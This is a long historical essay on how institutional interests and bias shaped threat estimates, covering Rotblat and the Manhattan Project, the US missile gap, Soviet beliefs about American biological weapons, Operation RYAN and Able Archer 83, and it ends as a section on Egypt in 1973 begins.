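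In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard. They recalled that they had meant the bomb as a defence against the Nazis, and asked that the United States use it only if Japan had refused to surrender and Truman himself had made the decision. The signatories had plainly not persuaded themselves that their original reason still held, but they were asking for limits on the bomb's use when the work was almost finished. According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, many scientists organised themselves only after the bombs had fallen on Japan.

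Motivated belief therefore seems to explain only part of what the scientists did. Those who cited curiosity or fear for their careers were admitting self-interest rather than building a respectable case, as Kunda's subjects did. A scientist could also put off the question until after the test without forming any new belief about whether the bomb was needed. Life at Los Alamos probably made this easier. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)* argues that the laboratory's environment encouraged people to ignore their ethical doubts, probably in part by design. No one had set a date or specified a finding that would oblige the scientists to reconsider, and Groves had strong reasons not to.

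### What the memoirs can settle

Most of what is known about these motives comes from people remembering them decades later, and the list of reasons for staying comes from Rotblat, who left the project. By 1985 he had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, so he had an interest in presenting his departure as principled. He admitted that he had omitted "extraneous personal elements" and that they might matter.

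Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls his departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, though "no less noble". Wellerstein reports Brown's argument that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists who wanted to go home and see their old chief, a known communist. Removing anyone who wasn't British would simplify matters for Chadwick, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool to revive the physics department there.

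Details of the story also changed. In 1985 Rotblat recalled Groves describing the defeat of the Soviets as "the real purpose" of the bomb, although he did not vouch for the exact words. In 1989 he called it "one purpose", which would mean that Germany could still have been the main one. His interviewer that year, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised that anyone had known in October 1944, before Strasbourg, that there was no German bomb. Rotblat insisted on the date. A 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, based on e-mails with him, assumes that the news came from Strasbourg. Rotblat may have been right about the date, since British intelligence had its own sources, but the sequence matters to his claim that this news made him decide to leave the project. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that his papers contradict parts of his account.

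Heisenberg's recollections were already unreliable in 1947, when he wrote that his last reactor had needed only a little more uranium. It had needed about twice as much. Park and colleagues could correct him because the measurements and some of the uranium survive. Similar checks can support parts of Rotblat's story. For example, Groves's appointment book shows that he visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so the dinner could have taken place. It cannot show what he said there, or why Rotblat's colleagues stayed.

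Letters and diaries from that winter would be better evidence. A small group of Rotblat's papers from Los Alamos survives, according to Cambridge University Library. He had packed his notes and correspondence in a box, which Chadwick helped him put on a train from Washington to New York. The box was missing when Rotblat arrived, and nobody ever found it.

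## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a coming "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In August 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have between 50 and 200 operational ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961. The actual number was four. The agencies had different budgets to protect but shared most of their evidence, and they had to set out their disagreements in one document. This makes it easier than usual to compare their estimates with their interests.

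### From bombers to missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the world's first artificial satellite, that October. In December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have only 65 by 1961.

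The figure of 500 seems to have come from an earlier mistake. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to a 1956 forecast that the Soviets could soon have 500 long-range bombers. American studies suggested that the Soviets would need about that many to attack the United States, and Air Force analysts thought the main bomber factory could produce them. CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers in photographs of Soviet bombers and found some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed.

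The agencies gave up the bomber forecast after Sputnik. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. Most CIA analysts went along because they had doubted only the number of bombers and still believed Moscow wanted a large force for attacking the United States.

### Estimating a force nobody could see

American radar in Turkey tracked Soviet missile test flights, and U-2 spy planes photographed the test ranges. Analysts learned a good deal about how the missiles performed, but very little about how many the Soviets were building. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because they considered the ICBM the one threat the United States could not answer.

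The August 1960 estimate, available in declassified form as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, acknowledges that the agencies had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production and could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. They therefore relied partly on indirect reasoning about Soviet strategic ideas, manufacturing habits and the apparent pace of the programme.

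They also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, in a first salvo. Such calculations depend heavily on guesses. Suppose an attacker wants at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 bases. If each missile has an 80 per cent chance of success, two per base are enough, or 200 in all, because the chance that both fail is only 4 per cent. If each missile has a 50 per cent chance, the attacker needs four per base, or 400 in all.

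The previous estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, had based its judgment of Soviet goals partly on calculations like these, but warned that the calculations were especially sensitive to their assumptions. By August 1960 the agencies had concluded that the results varied too much to be reliable. The method also assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy the bases, but a government that wanted only to deter an attack could have threatened American cities with far fewer missiles.

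The agencies described three possible Soviet programmes, and each chose the one it found most likely. The forecasts below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the actual numbers come from a later CIA study that Bird and Bird reprint.

| | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
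| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

Three other offices, including the State Department's intelligence bureau, placed the Soviet programme between the CIA and Air Force figures. The finished estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes.

### What each agency stood to gain

The Air Force operated America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. A large Soviet missile force would help it argue for a bigger budget, since it would have more targets to hit and would need spare bombers and missiles to replace those lost in a Soviet attack. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet force suited them better. The Navy's interest was less clear than the Army's, because it was about to put nuclear missiles on submarines, which would look more valuable if Soviet missiles could destroy bases on land.

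The CIA had no bombers or missiles to buy, but its analysts wanted a part in estimating Soviet strategic forces. Government directives left most military intelligence to the armed services, and proving the Air Force wrong was a good way for the CIA to gain that role. But the agency's director, Allen Dulles, had endorsed the earlier high forecasts, and a sharp reduction would have embarrassed him. These interests conflicted, so it is hard to say whether they favored a higher or lower CIA estimate.

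The order of the other forecasts matches the agencies' interests. There is reason to suspect motivated bias when people with the same evidence disagree in the direction of what each stands to gain, but one match is weak evidence of it. If interests had played no part and each of the four agencies had been equally likely to give the highest figure, the Air Force would still have had a one-in-four chance of doing so.

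The suspicion is stronger because the Air Force also gave higher figures for other weapons. In the State Department text, the Air Force expected more Soviet bombers from mid-1962 onwards than the other agencies did, and more launchers for medium-range missiles. The intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command, which would operate many of the new American weapons, were more alarmed still. They told audiences that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

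All these high figures could, however, have come from one sincere belief about Soviet intentions. Most of the agencies thought the Soviets wanted ICBMs mainly to deter an attack, and to strike first or retaliate if deterrence failed. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed in a footnote, arguing that Soviet leaders would seek military superiority so that they could either coerce the United States with threats or destroy it as a world power. A government with that aim might well want 700 launchers by 1963. Much of the disagreement about launchers was therefore about what Soviet leaders wanted, and photographs could not resolve that.

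The Air Force may have held this belief because it was good for the budget. But its officers had spent their careers planning how to win a nuclear war, and they may have assumed that Soviet officers thought the same way. That would be mirror imaging, an unmotivated bias. The Navy's low figures may also have come from an unmotivated bias. Kaplan reports that its intelligence chief, Keith Brewer, had worked on the American atomic bomb at Oak Ridge and for years could not believe that the Soviets had managed to build one, so he may simply have underrated Soviet engineers.

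### The Army's objection

The Army made a better argument than either of these in its footnotes to the August 1960 estimate. It said that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", meaning searches that had failed to find what a large missile programme should have produced. It argued that the other agencies' figures were unrealistically high because they had treated this evidence as insufficient.

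By April 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of around 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found signs of such a workforce. The Soviets were also testing fewer ICBMs than expected. An expert panel had predicted 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15.

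The other agencies replied that U-2 planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down one of the planes. According to the CIA history, the estimators decided that they could not take the lack of firm evidence of missile sites to mean there were none. That was correct, but a search that finds no sites should still make an analyst less confident that they exist.

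Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 75 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 1, that the Soviet Union has a large missile programme. A search would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the programme if it existed, and would certainly find nothing if it did not. If the search finds nothing, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If a second, independent search of the same quality also finds nothing, they fall to 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent. A large programme is still possible, but it should no longer be her best guess.

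The official forecasts came down slowly. In December 1957 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, and in February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 on launchers by that date. According to the CIA history, the estimators intended to adjust their forecasts fairly gradually. This would make sense if the new evidence had arrived gradually, but people also revise their views this way when they would rather not admit a large mistake.

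An analyst can also keep believing a forecast by doubting the evidence against it. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, heard that the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. He was right that this was too few for a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles, but he took it to mean that the CIA was missing tests. The agency eventually decided that the forecast was wrong.

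### The revision of September 1961

In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union, which covered more territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. By May the CIA had cut its own estimate of the force's size in mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100, and noted that a strict reading of the evidence could support a figure below 50.

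In September, after more satellite photographs, the agencies reduced their joint estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records their explanation that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. The agencies now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, a range that included the actual number.

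The Air Force dissented again. It estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963. It argued that the first missile had been available early and had performed well, so the Soviets must have deployed substantial numbers. But its figure for mid-1961 had dropped from 200 to 50 in 13 months. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. The agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, so the Air Force could still suppose that there were sites in the rest.

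The same photographs confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them in the western Soviet Union, within reach of America's European allies. This threat was real, and the agencies' August 1960 forecast of 250 launchers for mid-1961 was close. That accuracy makes it unlikely that they exaggerated every Soviet weapon out of habit. They had seen far more tests of medium-range missiles, so they had less need to guess.

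### The error all the agencies shared

Even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was more than 12 times the actual number of Soviet ICBMs. Competition for money explains this part of the error poorly, because the Army and Navy had nothing obvious to gain from overstating the Soviet force. A better explanation is that every agency expected the Soviets to deploy many of their first ICBM, because the agencies had seen it work and believed that Soviet leaders had every reason to want more.

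Rivalry between the services could explain at most the remaining difference of 150 launchers between the lowest and highest forecasts. It probably explains less, since the agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims and how to treat failed searches. The Army and Navy were not necessarily less biased than the Air Force, because they wanted a low number and the true number happened to be low. The Army deserves credit mainly because its argument about negative indications was sound on the evidence available in 1960.

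### The British comparison

British analysts worked from much of the same raw intelligence as the Americans but had no stake in how Washington divided its defence budget. A review of Huw Dylan's *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War* in Reviews in History says that Britain's Joint Intelligence Bureau did better than its American counterparts on the missile gap. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) finds little sign that bureaucratic interests inflated British estimates. British analysts generally expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it than the Americans did, and they were right.

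The comparison is less clear-cut than it sounds. In May 1959 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought the Soviet Union might have even "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962. Its later forecast of 85 to 100 for 1963 was excellent, but by then it had Penkovsky's reports and satellite photographs. Britain also had less reason to worry about ICBMs, because shorter-range missiles could already reach it. British estimates of those missiles were relatively poor for most of the period.

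British officials suspected their own air force of the opposite bias. The Royal Air Force (RAF) relied on bombers to deliver nuclear weapons, and missiles threatened to make bombers obsolete. In a 1960 review of military intelligence, Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer, a former head of the army, wrote that no air force could be expected to assess rockets "dispassionately". O'Daly takes him to mean that the RAF would underestimate Soviet missiles to keep its bomber squadrons. The Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, rejected this as a slur. Templer was not a neutral judge either, because the army competed with the RAF for money.

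The dispute over Blue Streak, a British missile planned for underground silos, gives Templer's suspicion some support. The missile would have been little use if the Soviets could destroy it in a surprise attack. The Air Ministry wanted Blue Streak, and appears to have believed that the Soviets would not build enough medium-range missiles for such an attack. An official study in 1959 assumed that they would have 300 to 400 by 1965, and the government cancelled the project in 1960. By 1965 the Soviets had deployed 608 missiles of one type alone.

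The Air Ministry therefore seems to have underestimated a real threat when a low estimate suited it. Its broader claim that Blue Streak would survive may have been sounder, because the Soviet missiles were only about half as accurate as the study had assumed. The British and American cases together suggest that air forces have no fixed tendency to exaggerate threats. Each air force seems to have leaned towards the estimate that favoured the weapons it wanted, much as laboratory participants' judgments shifted when experimenters changed which side they were on. But the two air forces differed in many other ways, and their interests were not randomly assigned.

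### Sputnik, Khrushchev and the 1960 election

Sputnik made it easier to believe in a large Soviet missile force, and Khrushchev encouraged that belief. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the "mass production" of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The Joint Intelligence Committee was more sceptical, and noted in early 1960 that Khrushchev often exaggerated his progress with missiles. Soviet deception and the shock of Sputnik help to explain why every American forecast was too high, but not why the forecasts differed so much, since all the agencies had been exposed to both.

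The missile gap was also useful to Democrats trying to win the 1960 presidential election. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, accused President Eisenhower of neglecting the danger, and Senator John F. Kennedy made similar charges. According to Kaplan, most of these critics had heard only the Air Force's figures and knew nothing of the U-2 flights. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues more generally that when analysts give a range, politicians can quote whichever end suits them.

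Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was cautious, but they did not know that some intelligence agencies expected 50. Because the Air Force supplied their numbers, they could be misled even when they reasoned carefully.

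In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. His testimony made the administration harder to believe, and senators suspected that officials had changed the measure to get a more comfortable answer. Dulles assured them that the forecasts had also changed because the CIA had learned more about the Soviet programme.

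Kennedy received an intelligence briefing on the missile gap during the campaign, as Day notes in *Of myths and missiles*. He probably could not have learned from it that the gap was false, because the official forecast for mid-1961 had changed little by the election. Eisenhower had reason to doubt the forecasts. In 1958 he had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster found that the old estimates had relied on mistaken assumptions about Soviet factories. Eisenhower could not check the missile forecasts directly, but he knew that similar methods had recently failed.

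In the CIA's own account, a 1968 paper, Howard Stoertz played down the agencies' responsibility. He had been a Soviet specialist on the staff that drafted the estimates, and he prepared the paper for the CIA's director to use with an incoming administration. He admitted that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet ICBM force, but said that their estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis without causing it. He blamed scarce evidence, Sputnik and the demands of defence planners. He mentioned the dissents from the Air Force and Army, but not what either service stood to gain.

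Bird and Bird, also former CIA analysts, are much harder on the Air Force. They write that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit, and they praise the CIA for correcting them. They acknowledge that the CIA's figures were also too high, and that its part in ending the missile gap helped it win a larger role in military intelligence.

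## Soviet beliefs about American biological weapons and a nuclear first strike

Soviet officials could not see American plans, and at least some suspected the United States of plans it did not have. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons, and it did so. About two years later, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, whose staff heard that the Americans were cheating. In 1981, Soviet intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of a nuclear attack that the West never intended to launch.

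### The renunciation and the Soviet expansion

The United States destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1970s, with American and foreign reporters watching. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the Americans. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), this text left out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

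According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. In a major war, at least seven or eight of its plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but reported to the military.

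*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Leitenberg held with former scientists from the programme. All those who had worked in its secret laboratories said they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The briefers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The briefers usually claimed that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

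### Why Moscow might have doubted Nixon

A state that destroys its stockpile sends a credible signal by giving up weapons, but its scientists can continue research without them, in buildings that look like any other laboratory. A Soviet official could therefore accept that the American weapons were gone and still reasonably wonder about the research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

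The earlier American programme had also been real. The intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967, in which Soviet leaders reviewed evidence of extensive American work on chemical and biological warfare and called for matching preparations. Officials who had been right about the American programme in 1967 had some reason to remain suspicious in 1970.

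Mirror imaging probably made Soviet officers more suspicious. In 1970 an American army journal published a doctor's article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may well have taken it for American policy. The story about universities and companies also resembles the Soviet Union's own practice of hiding weapons research inside Biopreparat.

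Other Soviet officials had something to gain from an American threat. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because the state had suppressed genetics until 1964. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov cared little about biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and funding.

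General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological weapons directorate, had a more direct interest. By the late 1960s some senior officers thought his programme was achieving nothing and considered ending it. Nixon's decision strengthened their case, because the Americans had concluded that biological weapons had little military use. But if the Americans had secretly continued their programme, that was a reason to keep Smirnov's. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov, with help from the GRU, the military intelligence service, probably told the General Staff that the American programme had continued. The GRU often exaggerated American strength to win funding for weapons projects.

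Zilinskas also believes that the heads of the KGB and GRU saw enough raw intelligence to know that the American programme had ended. If he is right, the briefings were strategic exaggeration, even if many of the people who gave or heard them were sincere. Leitenberg adds that between 1971 and 1992, Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work could be happening. As with the missing missile sites of 1960, each year of failed searching should have made the secret programme seem less likely.

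### False evidence from Washington

American disinformation may have led some Soviet officials to believe in a secret American programme. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

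Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the messages did not affect the decision to expand. The Central Committee documents he has seen never mention the messages, but the earliest dates from 1986, so the omission is weak evidence. The messages reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. An official who concluded from them that the Americans were cheating would have been wrong, but would not have been inflating the threat.

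### A decision that did not need a threat

Soviet leaders may have had reasons to expand their biological weapons program whether or not they believed Nixon had ended the American one. Zilinskas argues that new biological weapons appealed to the General Staff because no rival would know about them or be able to defend against them. This advantage would have been greater if the Americans had stopped. Many of the former scientists thought the weapons were meant for China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969 and had a far larger population. On this view, the claim that the Americans were cheating may have served mainly to motivate the program's staff.

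The surviving evidence doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most. All the Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain classified, and the officers who ran the programme have only denied that it existed or was offensive. Most of what is public comes from Biopreparat employees, who lacked the security clearance to know how their leaders reached the decision. For example, Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect, described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the Central Committee to act, but he had only heard about it from friends. Even the claim that Smirnov used the supposed American programme to persuade his colleagues is an inference from his position and interests.

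### The violation the West missed

Western governments made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages beyond it. The accident became notorious, but the world learned about the wider programme only after Pasechnik defected in 1989. Because the convention had no inspections, the Soviet Union could sign it and continue the programme. Its signature was therefore much weaker evidence of good faith than the destruction of the American stockpile.

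American officials were more concerned about chemical weapons. Harold Brown, the defence secretary from 1977, expected the Soviet Union to use them in a war even if NATO did not. Zilinskas attributes such fears to Soviet deception, which made Soviet chemical forces look stronger than they were. After the Cold War, General Andrian Danilevich, a leading Soviet strategist, said that his country had regarded chemical weapons as secondary and had kept them only for retaliation. He had an obvious reason to play down their importance, but Zilinskas also finds that chemical weapons had a minor role in Soviet doctrine.

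Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the biological programme. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the Soviet Union began RYAN, which the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls the country's biggest peacetime intelligence operation. RYAN, an acronym of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to give early warning of a surprise strike. Yuri Andropov, who still led the KGB in May 1981, worried that the United States was trying to gain military superiority. Many Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941, which caught their country unprepared.

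The operation depended on long lists of indicators. Miles's 2020 archival study, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, gives many examples. KGB officers abroad were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their treasures to safety. Any of these might accompany preparations for nuclear war, but most also happen in peacetime.

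A long list will therefore produce alarming reports even when nothing is wrong. The final version, completed in 1986, had 292 indicators. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a given week for an innocent reason, independently of the others. On average, about six will appear every week. The chance of a week with none is

0.98<sup>292</sup> ≈ 0.003

or about one week in every seven years. Six warning signs would then mean nothing, but an analyst in Moscow could know this only by first recording how many signs appear in ordinary weeks. Adding indicators makes the problem worse. In 1983, however, Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's security service, the Stasi, complained that the list was still too narrow.

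The officers' orders increased the bias. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The operation had high priority, so an officer who sent nothing probably risked looking negligent, while one who reported a harmless blood drive had merely followed instructions. In *The Vicious Circle of Intelligence* (Jones, 2014), Gordievsky describes the result as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow's fears determined what officers looked for, and their reports seemed to confirm those fears.

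Nobody in this process had to lie or believe anything false. An officer could accurately report that the lights were on late at the Ministry of Defence while privately thinking the cleaners were in. If he reported only the lights, his superiors would not learn of his doubts. The analyst in the earlier worked example gave less weight to reassuring reports, but here the organisation never asked for them.

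It is less certain how far the reports misled anyone. KGB headquarters had written the orders, so its analysts could have allowed for their effect on what officers reported. Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously, and Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time". But Gordievsky also told his British and American debriefers that reports from London had reinforced fears in Moscow. Both could be true if the political leaders who received the finished assessments knew less than the intelligence professionals about how officers had gathered the evidence.

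RYAN also included a computer model. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power. Miles argues that the system was still a research project in 1983. A month before NATO's Able Archer exercise that November, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about the system had yet to be made. This is good evidence that nobody would have started a war because of the model's results. It is weaker evidence about the officers' reports, because the KGB had sent lists of indicators to some of its foreign posts by February 1983.

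### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Europe. The exercise also had new features that year, including changed message formats and a simulated rise from normal readiness to general alert.

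Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended most other flights for about a week and placed air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed some of this activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. In a 1989 memorandum he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything he learned later.

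#### The case that Soviet leaders were afraid

In two special estimates in 1984, American intelligence agencies said that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The agencies treated the leaders' talk of war as propaganda. Perroots's memorandum led to a new review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The board concluded that Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise. It also concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

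The board relied heavily on the pattern of events. Soviet forces had shortened the time their missile submarines needed to launch, lengthened military service and stopped helping with the harvest. Each change could have an innocent explanation, but the board thought that together they strongly suggested fear. This is a reasonable way to use evidence, but it has the same weakness as RYAN's list. Anyone who searches a large military over several years will find many unusual events, and they are a warning only if they are more common than in normal years.

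The board also found that American deception might have added to Soviet fears, as it may have done with biological weapons. The FBI reported that American agencies had sometimes supplied double agents with material that Moscow could take as a sign of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

#### The case that they were not

Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and later interviews with Soviet officials, and reaches a different conclusion. East German officers knew much of the Able Archer script beforehand. They noted that its nuclear phase served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak account of the exercise is little more than a page long.

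Soviet leaders' behaviour also seems inconsistent with panic. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a frightened government would have been most watchful. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system had given a false warning of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty dismissed it, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgment.

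Miles argues that much of the case for a near-disaster depends on Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concluded that the war scare was real, but Miles points out that its account of the exercise relied on Gordievsky's published testimony and acknowledged that little else supported it.

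#### Weighing the two accounts

Miles has the better evidence about the Politburo, because American records of Soviet aircraft cannot show what Soviet leaders thought. He argues in War on the Rocks that evidence about their perceptions has to come from the Eastern bloc. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and East German officers may not have known what their Soviet counterparts feared. The Soviet officials who later denied any panic also had reputations to protect. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was governing from his sickbed, so the Politburo's minutes may not record everything important. His security staff, however, remembered no emergency visits.

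There is also some Soviet evidence of alarm. National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified records, includes a confidential Soviet military article from February 1984, which said that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from preparations for a large-scale attack. The writer may have meant it, or he may have been arguing for more resources. The collection also includes a CIA paper that expresses uncertainty about how far the war scare was real and how far Soviet agencies had used it for their own ends.

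The two accounts conflict less if Soviet leaders had several fears. In July 1981 Andropov told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov thought it wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way. In 1983 he warned a visiting American that war could begin through miscalculation. Miles accepts that both worries were sincere and rejects only the claim that Soviet leaders expected an attack that November. The evidence for that claim is weak. Local commanders may still have feared an attack, or simply prepared for the small chance of one. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history stated that the reason for the Soviet response "remains unclear". The department removed the note and its accompanying documents in 2025.

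The board's criticism of the 1984 estimates would hold even if the board were wrong about Soviet fear. The estimates gave the president one confident answer. The board recommended that analysts set out each serious explanation, with its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could have thought propaganda the most likely explanation and still warned that, if the fear was real, a provocative exercise might start a war.

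Some American officials also discounted a British warning about Able Archer because they suspected the motives behind it. They thought the Foreign Office was using the episode to get President Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles. Britain may well have wanted both, but its intelligence could still have been accurate.

Reagan was unsure whether Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either irrationally afraid or pretending to be, and that neither should influence American policy. In March 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the fear was real or all propaganda. The National Security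 Archive suggests that the fear was real and that the Soviets also used it as propaganda.

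## Egypt's war plans in 1973 and Iraq's weapons in 2002

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence service had advised the day before that war was unlikely. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and almost all of this was wrong. Official inquiries with access to secret files later found that analysts in both cases had settled on an assumption about a rival and then explained away the evidence against it. This led Israel to underestimate a threat and the United States to overestimate one.

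### The assumption about Egypt

Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and held the east bank of the Suez Canal with a small force. Most of its soldiers were reservists, so its defence depended on military intelligence giving enough warning to call them up.

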